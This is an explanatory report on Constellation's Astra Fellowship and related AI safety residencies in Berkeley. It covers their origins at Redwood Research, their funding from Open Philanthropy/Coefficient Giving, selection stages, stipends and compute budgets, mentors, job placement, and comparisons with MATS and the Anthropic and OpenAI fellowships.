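# Constellation's Astra Fellowship and Related AI Safety Residencies in Berkeley

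## What Constellation is and how its programmes began

The Astra Fellowship is a research programme for people who want to work full-time on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Constellation, a non-profit research centre in Berkeley, California, started Astra in January 2024 and is now running its third cohort. Fellows spend three to six months on a research project under a mentor, usually a senior researcher or strategist.

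Constellation is mainly a workplace for people from dozens of organisations, most of which recruit. The people there eat together and go to the same seminars. Some run experiments on AI models, some write policy, and some decide which projects a large philanthropic funder should pay for.

In a profile for job-seekers, Constellation explains why an office would run a fellowship. Unlike a conference, it says, a workspace operates all year, so relationships have time to develop, which makes it "a natural field-building hub" for newcomers. (Field-building means recruiting and training people for a young field.) The fellowship is also practical to run there because the mentors it needs already work in the building, as do many of the people who might employ its graduates. This is convenient for fellows but makes Astra's own contribution hard to isolate, since the same small network teaches, funds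 and hires.

Four organisations come up repeatedly in Astra's history. Redwood Research, a Berkeley non-profit founded in 2021, develops techniques for managing AI systems that might act against human interests. METR, known as ARC Evals until late 2023, is also a Berkeley non-profit and evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a philanthropic funder that has allocated more than $4 billion since 2014, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant to boost AI safety* (2025). MATS is the programme that applicants most naturally compare with Astra. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, describes it as the largest and best-known technical programme of its kind, with twelve weeks of full-time mentored research in Berkeley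 or London and an optional extension of six to twelve months.

### Origins at Redwood Research

Constellation began as a side project of Redwood Research. In an early hiring post, Redwood described it as a shared office it had created so that "longtermist" organisations, which give great weight to the distant future, could share knowledge and collaborate. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute often worked there. Redwood's board at the time consisted of Nate Thomas, its chief executive, and two people from organisations whose staff used the office: Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which was also a funder.

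The office soon had training programmes attached to it. When Constellation announced Astra on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, it cited two earlier programmes it had helped to run. One was MLAB, the ML for Alignment Bootcamp, which taught machine learning to people who wanted to work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend). The other was REMIX, Redwood's month-long research programme on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

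A footnote to the announcement gives Constellation's first placement figure. Over 15 past participants were by then working on AI safety at Anthropic, ARC Evals, ARC's theory team, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and Redwood. The footnote doesn't give the total number of participants, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Several of these employers had staff in the office where participants trained, since Redwood ran the office and people from Open Philanthropy and ARC worked there.

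Constellation split from Redwood in stages during 2023 and 2024. According to Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, which draws on US non-profit tax returns, a separate legal entity was formed and began operating in 2023. Redwood transferred to the new entity a $4,341,360 grant it had held for Constellation's use, along with other assets. This transfer made up nearly 90% of the entity's contributions that year.

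Salaries help narrow down the date. According to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, Redwood paid Thomas $183,333 in 2023, exactly eight months of a $275,000 salary. It paid James Bregan, its finance chief, $145,833, exactly seven months of a $250,000 salary. Bregan's title at Redwood a year earlier had been "Head of Constellation Operations". Lucido Data's *CONSTELLATION RESEARCH CENTER INC* shows that Constellation paid the remainder of each salary, and in 2024 it paid both of them almost exactly the full-year amounts. Bregan most likely changed employer around the start of August 2023 and Thomas a month later. Applications for the first Astra cohort closed that November.

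Constellation received tax-exempt status in January 2024, the month the first fellows arrived, according to the ruling date in Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc*. Redwood made a last transfer during 2024. Siviq, another service that republishes tax returns, lists a $250,000 grant and $429,955 of leasehold improvements (work done on rented premises). The entity has since changed its name from Constellation Research Center to Constellation Institute but kept the same tax number.

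Constellation is legally an independent non-profit, as it describes itself, although Cause IQ still labels it a subordinate of Redwood. The two organisations continued to share people. Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas* lists Thomas as chair of Redwood's board and chief executive of Constellation at the same time. Bregan was Redwood's secretary and treasurer in 2024 while drawing a salary from Constellation, and Redwood's return for that year says its books were kept at Constellation's suite and gives Constellation's telephone number. Constellation began as Redwood's side project but had become the larger of the two, with 13 employees in 2023 compared with the six Redwood reported for 2024.

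### Who paid for it

Open Philanthropy made all the large grants to Constellation that are on public record. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation* records the first, $3.0 million in June 2023 for the Berkeley office, which was then used by people from roughly 20 organisations, including some of Open Philanthropy's own staff. Good Ventures, a foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, also lists the award. Its entry, *Constellation*, dates the grant to May and still describes Constellation as "a project of Redwood Research". By April 2024, when Open Philanthropy added $3.2 million in general support, Constellation had become "an independent research center".

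In June 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $16.75 million for Constellation's activities and operating costs, including research, workshops on AI alignment, residencies and fellowships. It funded Astra's participants separately, giving $617,000 to AI Safety Support, another non-profit, for individuals taking part in the fellowship, and updated that amount in July 2024. If this grant covered the roughly 20 places in the first cohort and nothing else, it would come to about $31,000 per place.

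These awards total about $23.6 million, of which only the $617,000 is explicitly for Astra. The grant descriptions don't show how much of the $16.75 million went to the fellowship, so nobody outside Constellation can work out what a cohort costs.

The public record of grants to Constellation seems to end in the summer of 2024, before either of the 2026 cohorts. Constellation could have paid for much of 2026 out of its 2024 awards, so the gap need not mean a new, undisclosed donor. According to Lucido Data, its revenue rose from $6 million to $12.6 million in 2024, while its assets grew from $4.5 million to $18.3 million. That revenue is well short of the nearly $20 million that Open Philanthropy awarded it directly that year, so some of the money presumably reached the accounts later. Constellation also earns some income of its own. In 2023 it received $1.06 million for services, probably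 as fees from the organisations using the office.

Coefficient Giving provides funding, and its staff also mentor fellows. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, the programme's main page, lists 34 strategy and governance mentors, 13 of whom work for Coefficient Giving. A fellow can therefore work in an office that Coefficient Giving has paid for, get weekly advice from one of its grantmakers, and afterwards apply to it for a job or a grant. None of this is improper, and a young field with few experienced people may have little choice. But a job or grant from Coefficient Giving is weaker evidence of outside demand for Astra's fellows than one from an organisation with no such ties.

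### The Astra cohorts

| Cohort | Applications closed | Programme dates |
|---|---|---|
| First | 17 November 2023 | 8 January to 1 April 2024 |
| Second | 26 September 2025 | 5 January to 31 March 2026, with an extension to the end of June |
| Third | 3 May 2026 | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 |

Constellation offered about 20 places in the first Astra cohort and at the same time opened applications for a shorter programme for visiting researchers. Readers of the announcement asked how Astra differed from MATS, which was running that same winter. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans were advisors in both. One commenter recommended MATS for its larger cohort of 50 to 60, its established support staff and its alumni network, and Astra for anyone mainly interested in AI governance. MATS had no governance mentors that winter, while Astra had Daniel Kokotajlo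 and Richard Ngo, as well as staff from ARC Evals and Open Philanthropy. Constellation replied that most of the advisors were different and that fellows would be in its office, where they could talk to the researchers who worked there.

Constellation then ran no Astra cohort for 21 months. USC Computer Science's *[PhD] Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), a newsletter item from September 2025, describes Constellation as "launching the second Astra Fellowship", which rules out a less publicised cohort in between. Constellation has not published a reason for the gap. The June 2024 grants expressly covered fellowships and arrived less than three months after the first cohort ended, so lack of money is not a convincing explanation. Constellation was still a new organisation with a small staff and may have put building up the center first, but that is a guess.

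The third cohort followed much sooner, about eleven weeks after the second one's extension ended. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, the call for applications to one of its two tracks, gives only the months, September 2026 to February 2027. The exact days in the table come from Granted AI, a listings site, and deserve some caution because the same entry lists an acceptance date from the previous round, 6 November, which is almost two months after the third cohort's start.

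*Astra Fellowship 2027* (Isaac O, 2026) advertised a five-month programme on the website Opportunities for Youth on 16 September 2026, two days after the third cohort's start date. Constellation's own pages show no sign of such a round. In late November its Astra page offered only a form for registering interest in the next cohort, as Larkin had also found on 4 November. The advertisement looks recycled, because its web address still contains the title of Opportunities for Youth's *Constellation Astra Fellowship 2026* (2025), which the site had published exactly a year earlier. Constellation may well run Astra again in 2027, but it had not announced dates as of late November.

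Constellation's own page is also unclear. In November 2026, when the third cohort was already under way, it still carried the timetable for the January 2026 cohort and a note that the next one might begin "as soon as Summer 2026".

### Constellation in late 2026

Constellation now describes its work as four strategies. Mobilization means identifying talented people and placing them in influential roles. Incubation means supporting founders of new organisations, and growth means helping existing organisations expand. Convening, the strategy closest to the original office, means bringing people in the field together to coordinate. Astra belongs mostly to mobilization, with some incubation for fellows who would rather start an organisation than join one. The harms Constellation hopes to reduce are humans permanently losing control to AI, mass deaths or extinction, and large authoritarian regimes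 that nobody can dislodge.

Nicole Ross is Constellation's interim chief executive. Ross previously ran its convening team and, before that, worked at Coefficient Giving, the charity evaluator GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The Org's *Nate Thomas* now lists Thomas as a co-founder, former chief executive and advisor, but does not date the change. Constellation's staff page does not name a permanent successor.

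That page lists 34 people, compared with 13 employees in 2023. Eight are on the research programmes team, which supports Astra's fellows and fellowships that Anthropic and OpenAI run in partnership with Constellation. The rest include event organisers, staff of a programme that arranges briefings for senior decision-makers, and an executive chef.

The wider community has grown too, though by how much depends on what Constellation is counting. Its profile for job-seekers gives a figure of more than 200 people a week, its job advertisement *Senior Business Operations Generalist* more than 250, and the Astra page more than 300 weekly visitors. The call for the third cohort instead cites "300+ weekly visits", which could mean fewer than 300 people, since a researcher who comes in every weekday makes five visits.

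## How Astra selects, supports and places its fellows

Applicants to the autumn 2026 cohort chose between two streams. Fellows in the empirical stream do machine-learning research on topics such as AI control (preventing a model from causing serious harm even if it is trying to) and scalable oversight (finding ways for people to supervise AI work they could not easily judge unaided). Fellows in the strategy and governance stream study what governments, AI companies and the safety field should do about catastrophic risks.

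Constellation tells applicants that they need no prior AI safety experience, though this is truer of the empirical stream than of the strategy stream. Empirical applicants need strong Python skills, a basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, and the ability to work through ambiguous problems on their own, though some mentors want more. Constellation wants all strategy applicants to have had some earlier involvement in the field, and it expects the strongest to already know the catastrophic risks in depth.

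### Getting in

Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* describes four selection stages, which are an initial screening, a coding test and reference check, work tests (short assignments that resemble the job), and an interview. Applicants need at least two references, and Constellation encourages them to include one from its own network if they can.

yeedrag (2025), a successful applicant to the previous cohort, counted 17.5 hours spent on the process in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*: three on the application, two on the coding test, seven on work tests, five on a research assessment and half an hour in an interview. The work tests came from Redwood and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and both required essays. For the research assessment, applicants received a topic and had five hours to form hypotheses,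 run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. David Lindner of Google DeepMind conducted the interview, which began with a coding problem that yeedrag explained aloud but didn't finish, then turned to a research proposal from the application that yeedrag had partly forgotten. yeedrag still received an offer from Scott Emmons, another Google DeepMind mentor.

Organisations that might later hire fellows helped select them. Constellation ran the process, but Redwood and the UK institute set their own tests, and a mentor accepted each fellow.

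Astra also shared part of its selection with MATS that winter, so applicants could use the same coding score and references for both. With full marks on the coding test, yeedrag got into Astra but not MATS. Because yeedrag's referees were a manager at an insurance company and a professor, a reference from inside Constellation's network was evidently not essential. However, yeedrag wrote of wanting to "return" to Constellation, and so probably had some earlier connection there.

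The autumn 2026 round kept the coding test. An applicant asked whether anyone had heard back after the test, in a comment on bruce's Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the round. The list of stages does not include the five-hour research assessment, though Constellation may count it as a work test.

The strategy stream has no common coding test. After the first screening, mentors set their own work tests or ask for writing samples while Constellation checks references, and then comes the interview. Constellation planned to choose fellows from roughly three groups:

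- People with several years of full-time AI safety work who want to take on a neglected problem, such as concentration of power or ways to verify that others are keeping to agreements about AI.
- Junior people who have shown good strategic thinking but have little full-time experience, such as MATS alumni.
- Mid-career professionals from fields such as policy, national security, law or the AI industry who have already had some serious exposure to AI safety, for example through another fellowship.

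Constellation considers the experienced group for an "independent" route, in which its own staff support fellows instead of a mentor. It expected to take only a few such fellows and says it has a high bar for them. People in the other two groups will often have completed another programme already. For them, the strategy stream is closer to a last step before a job than a way into the field, and some would probably have found AI safety work without it.

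Neither call for applications gives an acceptance rate, and outside estimates are rough. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026) gives a guess of 3 to 10% for full-time, paid, in-person fellowships as a group, but says its author lacks exact rates. It puts MATS at about 5% for summer 2026. Anthropic's fellowship took 32 people from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025, or at most 1.6%. Astra's rate could fall anywhere in the range of these figures.

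Most applicants get a rejection letter, and Constellation's seems to be good. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), which compares letters from more than 20 organisations, names it among the best because it explains what past applicants did that stood out and gives different advice to people at different career stages. Applicants to the strategy stream also join a pool that Constellation can draw on for later programmes.

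### Mentors and research managers

Constellation pairs each empirical fellow with a mentor at the start of the programme. The host organisation, usually the mentor's employer, proposes projects, and the fellow and mentor choose one together. Most strategy fellows work on something close to their mentor's own priorities. Mentors or their organisations therefore largely determine the range of projects in both streams, with the independent route as the main exception.

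Fellows meet their mentor once a week. The mentor provides research judgement, such as whether a question is worth asking or a result is convincing. The autumn cohort lasts 21 weeks, so a fellow can expect about 20 meetings, with messages and office hours in between.

A research manager from Constellation also meets the fellow weekly. Constellation's job advertisement, *Research Program Manager*, describes the role as a mix of people management, project management, coaching and performance management. A mentor with a full-time job elsewhere may not notice for weeks that a project has stalled, and a fellow may not want to admit it to someone who could soon be hiring. The research manager is meant to catch such problems early. But the advertised job also includes helping to place fellows, so they have some reason to be guarded with the research manager too.

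Strategy fellows also get some structured training. Constellation planned exercises in which they explain how their work would make a difference and test their plans against the incentives of policymakers and AI companies.

The fellowship takes place almost entirely in person. Fellows based in the UK can work from the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office. Constellation considers remote work only in rare cases. It supports J-1 exchange visas and work authorization for foreign students on F-1 visas.

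### Pay and compute

Every fellow receives $8,400 a month, or $42,000 over five months. Empirical fellows can also spend up to $15,000 a month on compute (rented processing power for experiments), or $75,000 in total. An empirical fellow can cost up to $117,000 before staff, meals and office space. A strategy fellow has no listed compute budget but gets $2,000 to attend workshops and conferences, for a total of $44,000.

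The compute figure is a maximum, and actual spending must vary a lot because a fellow who trains models will use far more compute than one who mainly queries them. Constellation has not said how many people are in the autumn cohort. If it has 20 fellows, as the first cohort did, split evenly between the streams, it would cost up to $1.61 million in stipends, travel and compute.

### Who the mentors are

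Constellation lists 11 empirical mentors on its main programme page. Five work at Redwood: Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt, Julian Stastny, Aryan Bhatt and Alexa Pan. Two, Owain Evans and Jan Betley, are at the research group Truthful AI, and one is at SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic take part through their companies' own safety fellowships, which Constellation helps to run, leaving eight mentors from three organisations in Astra's empirical stream.

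The current list of mentors applicants could choose from includes nobody from METR or Google DeepMind. Both had mentors in the January 2026 round, according to the copy of that call on Opportunities for Youth, which lists Michael Chen of METR, Emmons of Google DeepMind and several people from Anthropic. The current list may be incomplete, because the strategy stream's call names the research organisation Forethought as a host but no listed mentor gives it as an employer.

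The strategy list is longer but also draws heavily on one employer, Coefficient Giving, which supplies 13 of the 34 mentors. Five are from the Safe AI Forum and four from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Three are from the think tank IAPS and two from RAND. Of the remaining seven, six are spread across small organisations and one works independently.

At least three of the 45 mentors were fellows in the first cohort. Bhatt now runs a team at Redwood, and Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean co-founded the AI Futures Project.

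### From fellow to employee

The simplest way for a fellow to get a job after Astra is to join their mentor's employer. Constellation says it expects many fellows to join organisations that take part in the programme, and it offers to connect the others with openings elsewhere in its network.

For the employer, the fellowship works as a long job trial. A normal hiring process might provide a CV, a few hours of test work and some interviews. With an Astra fellow, the employer helps shape the project, and one of its senior people follows the work for five months. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 800 hours, compared with the seven yeedrag spent on work tests for two organisations. By the end, the mentor knows how the fellow deals with a failed experiment or an unclear instruction, which is hard to learn from an interview. Astra covers the stipend and compute, so the employer mainly contributes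 the mentor's time. The fellow also finds out what the work and the people are like before committing.

A trial like this can help employers choose whom to hire even if the fellow learns nothing. A later job offer could therefore mean that Astra made someone a better researcher, or that it revealed a good researcher whom the employer might otherwise have overlooked or found later. Bhatt credits Shlegeris with teaching "a lot about doing good research", so at least one fellow feels they got training as well.

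The trial also covers only one employer, which can hire a fellow only if it has a vacancy. Redwood provides most of the empirical stream's own mentors but has a small staff, so it is unlikely to hire more than a few fellows from any cohort.

Fellows who don't join their host can turn to Constellation's talent mobilization team. According to Constellation's job advertisement *Talent Mobilization Program Lead*, the team's leader tracks which organisations are hiring and where the field is short of people, and decides how to find, vet and match candidates. A second advertisement, *Talent Mobilization Program Manager*, describes a manager who helps individuals understand their options, introduces them personally to employers and coordinates the hand-off. The manager may also run the fellowship's application cycles, so Constellation can consider what employers want when it selects fellows, months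 before they apply for jobs.

These advertisements describe what Constellation wants the team to do, but give no figures on how many introductions lead to offers. Their definition of placement includes contract, advisory and project-based work as well as full-time jobs.

Fellows who would rather start an organisation can get help with business operations, communications, hiring and fundraising. It is unclear whether this help includes funding, because the calls for both streams promise "operational and financial support", while the main programme page mentions only advisory services. Constellation also has a separate Incubator for new organisations. Constellation's *Finding, connecting, and supporting top talent in AI safety* says the Incubator provides four months of funding, operational support and access to experts.

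### How the design has changed

Constellation added much of this support after Astra began. When it announced the first cohort in 2023, it offered research with experienced advisors, as it then called mentors, and the chance to meet people in its office, but did not mention a placement service. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support Astra Fellowship*, the funder's record of its grant for participants, likewise describes a programme that pairs independent researchers with advisors for a project of two to three months. By the autumn 2025 call, the programme included career coaching and recruiting help, and fellows who did well could stay for up to three more months.

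| | January 2024 | January 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 3 months, with a possible extension of up to 3 more | 5 months |
| Size | About 20 places | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pay | Housing, travel and a stipend of unstated size | Stipend, described only as competitive | $8,400 a month |
| Research budget | Not stated | About $15,000 a month for compute | Up to $15,000 a month for compute (empirical); $2,000 for travel (strategy) |
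| Streams | No formal streams in the announcement | Five: empirical, governance and policy, security, strategy, field-building | Two: empirical, strategy and governance |
| Mentors | Included Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger, Owain Evans, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and ARC Evals staff | Included staff of Redwood, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, METR and the UK AI Security Institute | 11 empirical, 5 of them from Redwood; 34 strategy, 13 of them from Coefficient Giving |

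Extending the programme from three months to five gives fellows more time to finish research that an employer can judge. In a three-month programme, a fellow who spends two weeks choosing a project and a month looking for work has about half the time left for research. But people who have to leave a job or interrupt a degree to attend give up more time for the longer programme, with no guarantee of a job at the end.

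### Choosing between Astra and MATS

A copy of the forum thread *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship* (2023) shows that Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote the comment comparing Astra with MATS. The two programmes were competing for applicants that winter, so Kidd had an interest in how they compared. The points Kidd conceded to Astra therefore deserve more weight than the praise for MATS.

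Kidd called Astra "an obviously better choice" for people mainly interested in AI governance, working with ARC Evals, AI ethics (Astra had Rob Long), or "worldview investigations", meaning research on large questions that shape a funder's priorities. Astra had Cotra, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden for worldview investigations, while MATS had no mentors from Open Philanthropy. The advantages Kidd listed for MATS were its training for future research leaders, its four-month extension and its experience of running cohorts of 30, 58 and 60 people, whereas Astra had not yet run.

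Three years later, some of this advice is out of date. MATS now covers governance, has mentors from the AI Futures Project and opened a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. Astra has research managers and a placement team, but it currently lists no mentors from METR (formerly ARC Evals). Astra's connection with Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) looks stronger than it did then.

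MATS remains much larger than Astra. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort. MATS pays less in cash. For the winter 2027 cohort, Larkin lists a stipend of $1,250 a week, or $15,000 over 12 weeks, plus $2,000 a week for compute, or $24,000 in total. But MATS also provides housing in Berkeley or a housing stipend in London, whereas Astra's 2026 terms do not mention housing, so an Astra fellow paying rent in Berkeley may be less far ahead than the monthly figures suggest. Astra's compute budget is larger, at up to $15,000 a month compared with a little under $9,000 at MATS.

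Someone who wants a wide choice of technical mentors will probably do better at MATS. Astra is a better fit for someone who already hopes to work at Redwood or Coefficient Giving, or who wants five months on one project without having to win an extension. Applying to both is sensible, particularly if the two programs still accept the same coding score and references.

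## The visiting and residency programmes beside Astra

Constellation opened its first visiting programme, the Visiting Researcher Program, together with Astra. The two shared an application deadline and both started on 8 January 2024. The visiting programme was for about 20people, who continued their existing research from Constellation's office until 1 March, a month before the Astra fellows finished. According to *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship*, both groups received housing and travel, but only Astra's fellows got a stipend. Constellation evidently expected the visitors to have a salary or grant already.

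### The Visiting Fellowship

The programme's successor, the Visiting Fellowship, is based on the same assumption. It admits people who work full-time on AI safety or closely related work at a university, AI company, think tank, non-profit or government. Constellation takes a new cohort every quarter, and fellows stay for three to six months.

Constellation's Visiting Fellowship offers housing in Berkeley, travel, weekday lunches and dinners, and access to the office at any hour. There is no stipend, although Constellation may arrange a paid residency or help find money for someone who could not otherwise come. Fellows should be in the office at least three days a week on average, but they set their own hours and have no compulsory activities. They can't take part remotely or stay for more than six months in any two years.

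That limit presumably keeps places free for newcomers. In a call for applications in May 2025, Constellation said it wanted people who had not spent much time in its office, and it designed the programme to make visits easier for people outside the San Francisco Bay Area. It described the fellowship as a place to work from, "as opposed to a mentorship program or a job". The ideal candidate already had funding, and either had a mentor or was experienced enough to work without one. Constellation estimated that the application would take 20 to 45 minutes. yeedrag spent 17.5 hours applying to Astra, but Constellation has to judge whether Astra applicants can do the work, whereas a visiting fellow's employer or funder has usually judged that already.

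A programme with no mentors or curriculum can still change a career, because it introduces people to possible employers and collaborators. Constellation gives the example of a lunch where one person describes a project, another offers to help, and they end up working together. A researcher in another city can read Redwood's papers but may not know what its staff are trying next, or whether it would be a good place to work, and Redwood may never have heard of the researcher. A few months in the same building can fix both problems, and free housing lets the visitor try out Berkeley before deciding to move there.

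Alex Mallen's is the clearest recorded case. As a visiting fellow, Mallen worked with the interpretability team at EleutherAI, another AI research group, on how to get capable AI systems to reveal what they know when people can check only some of their answers. Mallen now works at Redwood. In a testimonial in Constellation's *Programs*, Mallen says that without the fellowship, a lasting move to Berkeley and the Redwood job would both have been unlikely, at least within the next year. So the fellowship may have brought the job forward without being the only way to get it. Constellation also chose which testimonials to publish, so Mallen's isn't evidence of how often this happens.

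Another visitor, Erik Jenner, says the fellowship refined their views on AI safety and introduced ideas that later became influential. Jenner is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, but does not say that the fellowship led to the job. Alan Chan was already a research fellow at the Centre for Governance of AI and was finishing a PhD at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Chan used the visit to outline infrastructure that could help people use AI agents safely.

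Constellation's *Visiting Fellows* profiles Chan and Mallen with three others from 2024: Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research institute Epoch AI; Sarah Schwettmann, an MIT researcher and co-founder of the AI research lab Transluce; and Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer who studied how liability and insurance could make AI developers act more responsibly. Only Mallen's profile clearly describes a change of employer. The programme probably helps most visitors more with their existing work than with their job prospects, which fits its stated aim of helping them make intellectual progress and strengthen their networks.

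### The Constellation Residency and its closest replacement

The Constellation Residency was a year-long salaried post for experienced people doing self-directed work. It suited someone with a research agenda but no employer to fund it, since the Visiting Fellowship provided housing and food but no salary.

The Residency was running by June 2025, when Constellation was telling applicants for its autumn visiting cohort how the two programmes differed. *Talent Mobilization Lead*, a job advertisement, says that Constellation supports individual researchers "via our Residency", and another advertisement used the same words in about August 2025. In a recruiter advertisement posted on 30 January, Constellation (2026) repeated almost the whole sentence but left out the Residency. Someone seems to have removed it on purpose, because the rest of the sentence had not been updated and still described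 Astra as a past programme, although its second cohort had started that month.

By November 2026 the Residency was no longer on Constellation's list of programmes, and its old web address led only to that list. It most likely closed to new applicants between August 2025 and January 2026, though Constellation does not appear to have announced this. Constellation may still arrange a paid residency for a visiting fellow without funding, which could be what remains of the programme.

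MATS is about to offer something similar. Its new Residency lasts 6 to 24 months and pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. Residents can work from its offices in Berkeley, London or Washington, DC, and must be there in person for at least a third of their stay. They choose their own research and can consult outside advisors, who do not supervise them. MATS reviews their progress after each block of work, typically every 12 weeks.

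The MATS Residency has three tracks, called Bridge, Anchor and Incubation. Bridge is for experienced researchers from neighbouring fields who need time to build a body of safety work. Anchor is a two-year staff post for people who want to pursue an independent agenda outside a PhD or postdoc. Incubation is for founders of new research agendas or organisations. MATS plans to admit up to 30 residents a year. The first will start in early 2027, so the programme has no results yet.

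### The Generator Residency

Despite its name, the Generator Residency is more like Astra than like the Constellation Residency. It lasts three months and trains fairly junior people, but for jobs other than research. These "generalists" manage programmes, recruit staff, organise events, or start organisations. Constellation runs it with Kairos, which also supports university AI safety groups and runs SPAR, a research training programme. Kairos says it was founded in mid-2024, and it has since raised $50 million.

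When they announced the residency in April 2026, Kairos and Constellation argued that the field had built many routes into research and very few into other work. They counted more than 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, and about seven fellowships for other kinds of work, with around 300 places. They estimated that Astra's few field-building places and Pathfinder, Kairos's programme for university organisers, together led to only 5 to 10 generalist hires a year. In their experience, a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applications but often no more than five from people who meet the core requirements.

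Those requirements include commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety, so employers could reduce the shortage by asking for less. Kairos and Constellation partly accept this. They think organisations can hire experienced outsiders for finance, law and human resources, but that a programme manager needs to know the field well enough to spot opportunities outsiders would miss. Their evidence comes from their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. Both run training programmes, so they have an interest in finding a shortage, but as employers they should also know which jobs are hard to fill.

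The first cohort ran from 15 June to 28 August 2026, with 27 residents. The programme offered $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. Residents were to spend the first few weeks pitching projects and meeting people at Constellation, then carry out a project alone or in a group. They had project budgets and mentors from organisations such as Redwood and METR, and some could stay for another three months. Kairos and Constellation hoped that most residents looking for work would have a full-time job by August 2027, a year after the programme's end. It's too early to judge whether they will.

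Most of the projects in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* involve recruiting, training or placing other people. Bryan Sukidi built a directory that lets organisations share information about their programmes' applicants, with consent. MATS and Constellation are working with Kairos on an early pilot. Sean Ahrens worked mainly on Constellation's Incubator but also advised the Astra team, which had by then accepted some founders and people thinking of becoming founders. Eliana Du was chief of staff to Nicole Ross and helped with Constellation's search for a chief executive. Matthew Kenney was an exception, building tools for research on the welfare of AI models.

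Training people to build programmes that train more people is somewhat circular. It is worthwhile only if enough organisations other than these programmes eventually hire the participants.

Two of the projects have already become programmes that Larkin recommends to career-changers. Manon Kempermann and Damin Curtis set up the Longitude DC Intensive, an eight-day course that introduces 15 early- and mid-career technical AI safety professionals to US policy work. Fernando Smith's M3 seems to have changed. It was a "mentorless matching platform for AI security" during the summer, but in November Larkin described it as a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Both were on Larkin's map within ten weeks of the residency's end, but neither has published job outcomes.

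### Fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI

Constellation also helps AI companies run their own fellowships. In the four-month Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic provides mentors, research areas, a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute. Anthropic says Constellation manages the applications and interviews and runs the Berkeley workspace, and called it its "official recruiting partner" in a January 2026 posting. Constellation's research managers also support the fellows, and Constellation says a few of these managers have contributed enough to merit authorship of a paper.

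Anthropic does not state who makes the final admission decision. Constellation handles the interviews, but fellows are matched with projects and mentors, so Anthropic's researchers presumably have a large say.

Anthropic's stipend is about $16,700 a month, roughly twice Astra's. Someone who could get into either programme has a strong financial reason to choose Anthropic's, unless they need a visa, which Anthropic can't sponsor for fellows. The fellowship is also a fairly direct route into the company. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. In a mid-year posting, it gave 25 to 50%, which may be the range across cohorts.

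The later posting also mentions fellows on "capabilities-focused projects", which aim to make models more capable. Constellation provides programme support only to the safety and security fellows. But the statement that it manages applications isn't limited to those fellows, so it may also process candidates for the capabilities projects. This would be an awkward role for a non-profit whose purpose is to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

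OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship in April 2026 as a pilot, with the same application deadline and programme dates as Astra's third cohort. The fellowship provides mentors, a monthly stipend, compute and credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows can work at Constellation or remotely, and OpenAI expects each to produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper or a dataset. OpenAI says "we will review all submissions", but directs applicants' questions to a Constellation email address. It therefore seems to select the fellows itself, with Constellation handling the correspondence and supporting the fellows, as Constellation's staff page confirms.

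The overlap makes it easy to credit Astra with other programmes' results. An Anthropic fellow may sit near Astra's fellows and have a research manager from the same team, but if Anthropic then hires that fellow, the hire counts as a result of Anthropic's programme.

### Which programme suits whom

The table leaves out the Constellation Residency, which appears to have stopped taking applications. The table's last row covers the short visits that Constellation offers to selected people without a formal fellowship.

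| Career stage | Programme | Length | What participants receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically strong, with little or no AI safety experience | Astra, empirical stream | 5 months | $8,400 a month, compute, a mentor and a research manager |
| Technically strong and hoping to work with a particular company's researchers | Anthropic Fellows Program or OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 4 months (Anthropic); about 5 months (OpenAI) | Stipend, compute and a company mentor |
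| Some AI safety background, aiming for strategy or policy work | Astra, strategy and governance stream | 5 months | $8,400 a month, usually a mentor, and a research manager |
| Early-career generalist | Generator Residency | 3 months | $6,000 a month, housing, travel, a project budget and mentors |
| Already funded and working full-time on AI safety | Visiting Fellowship | 3 to 6 months | Housing, travel, meals and office space, but no stipend |
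| Experienced researcher who needs a salary to pursue their own agenda | MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | $155,000 to $285,000 a year, compute and advisors |
| Founder of a new AI safety organisation | Constellation's Incubator | 4 months | Funding, operational support and access to experts |
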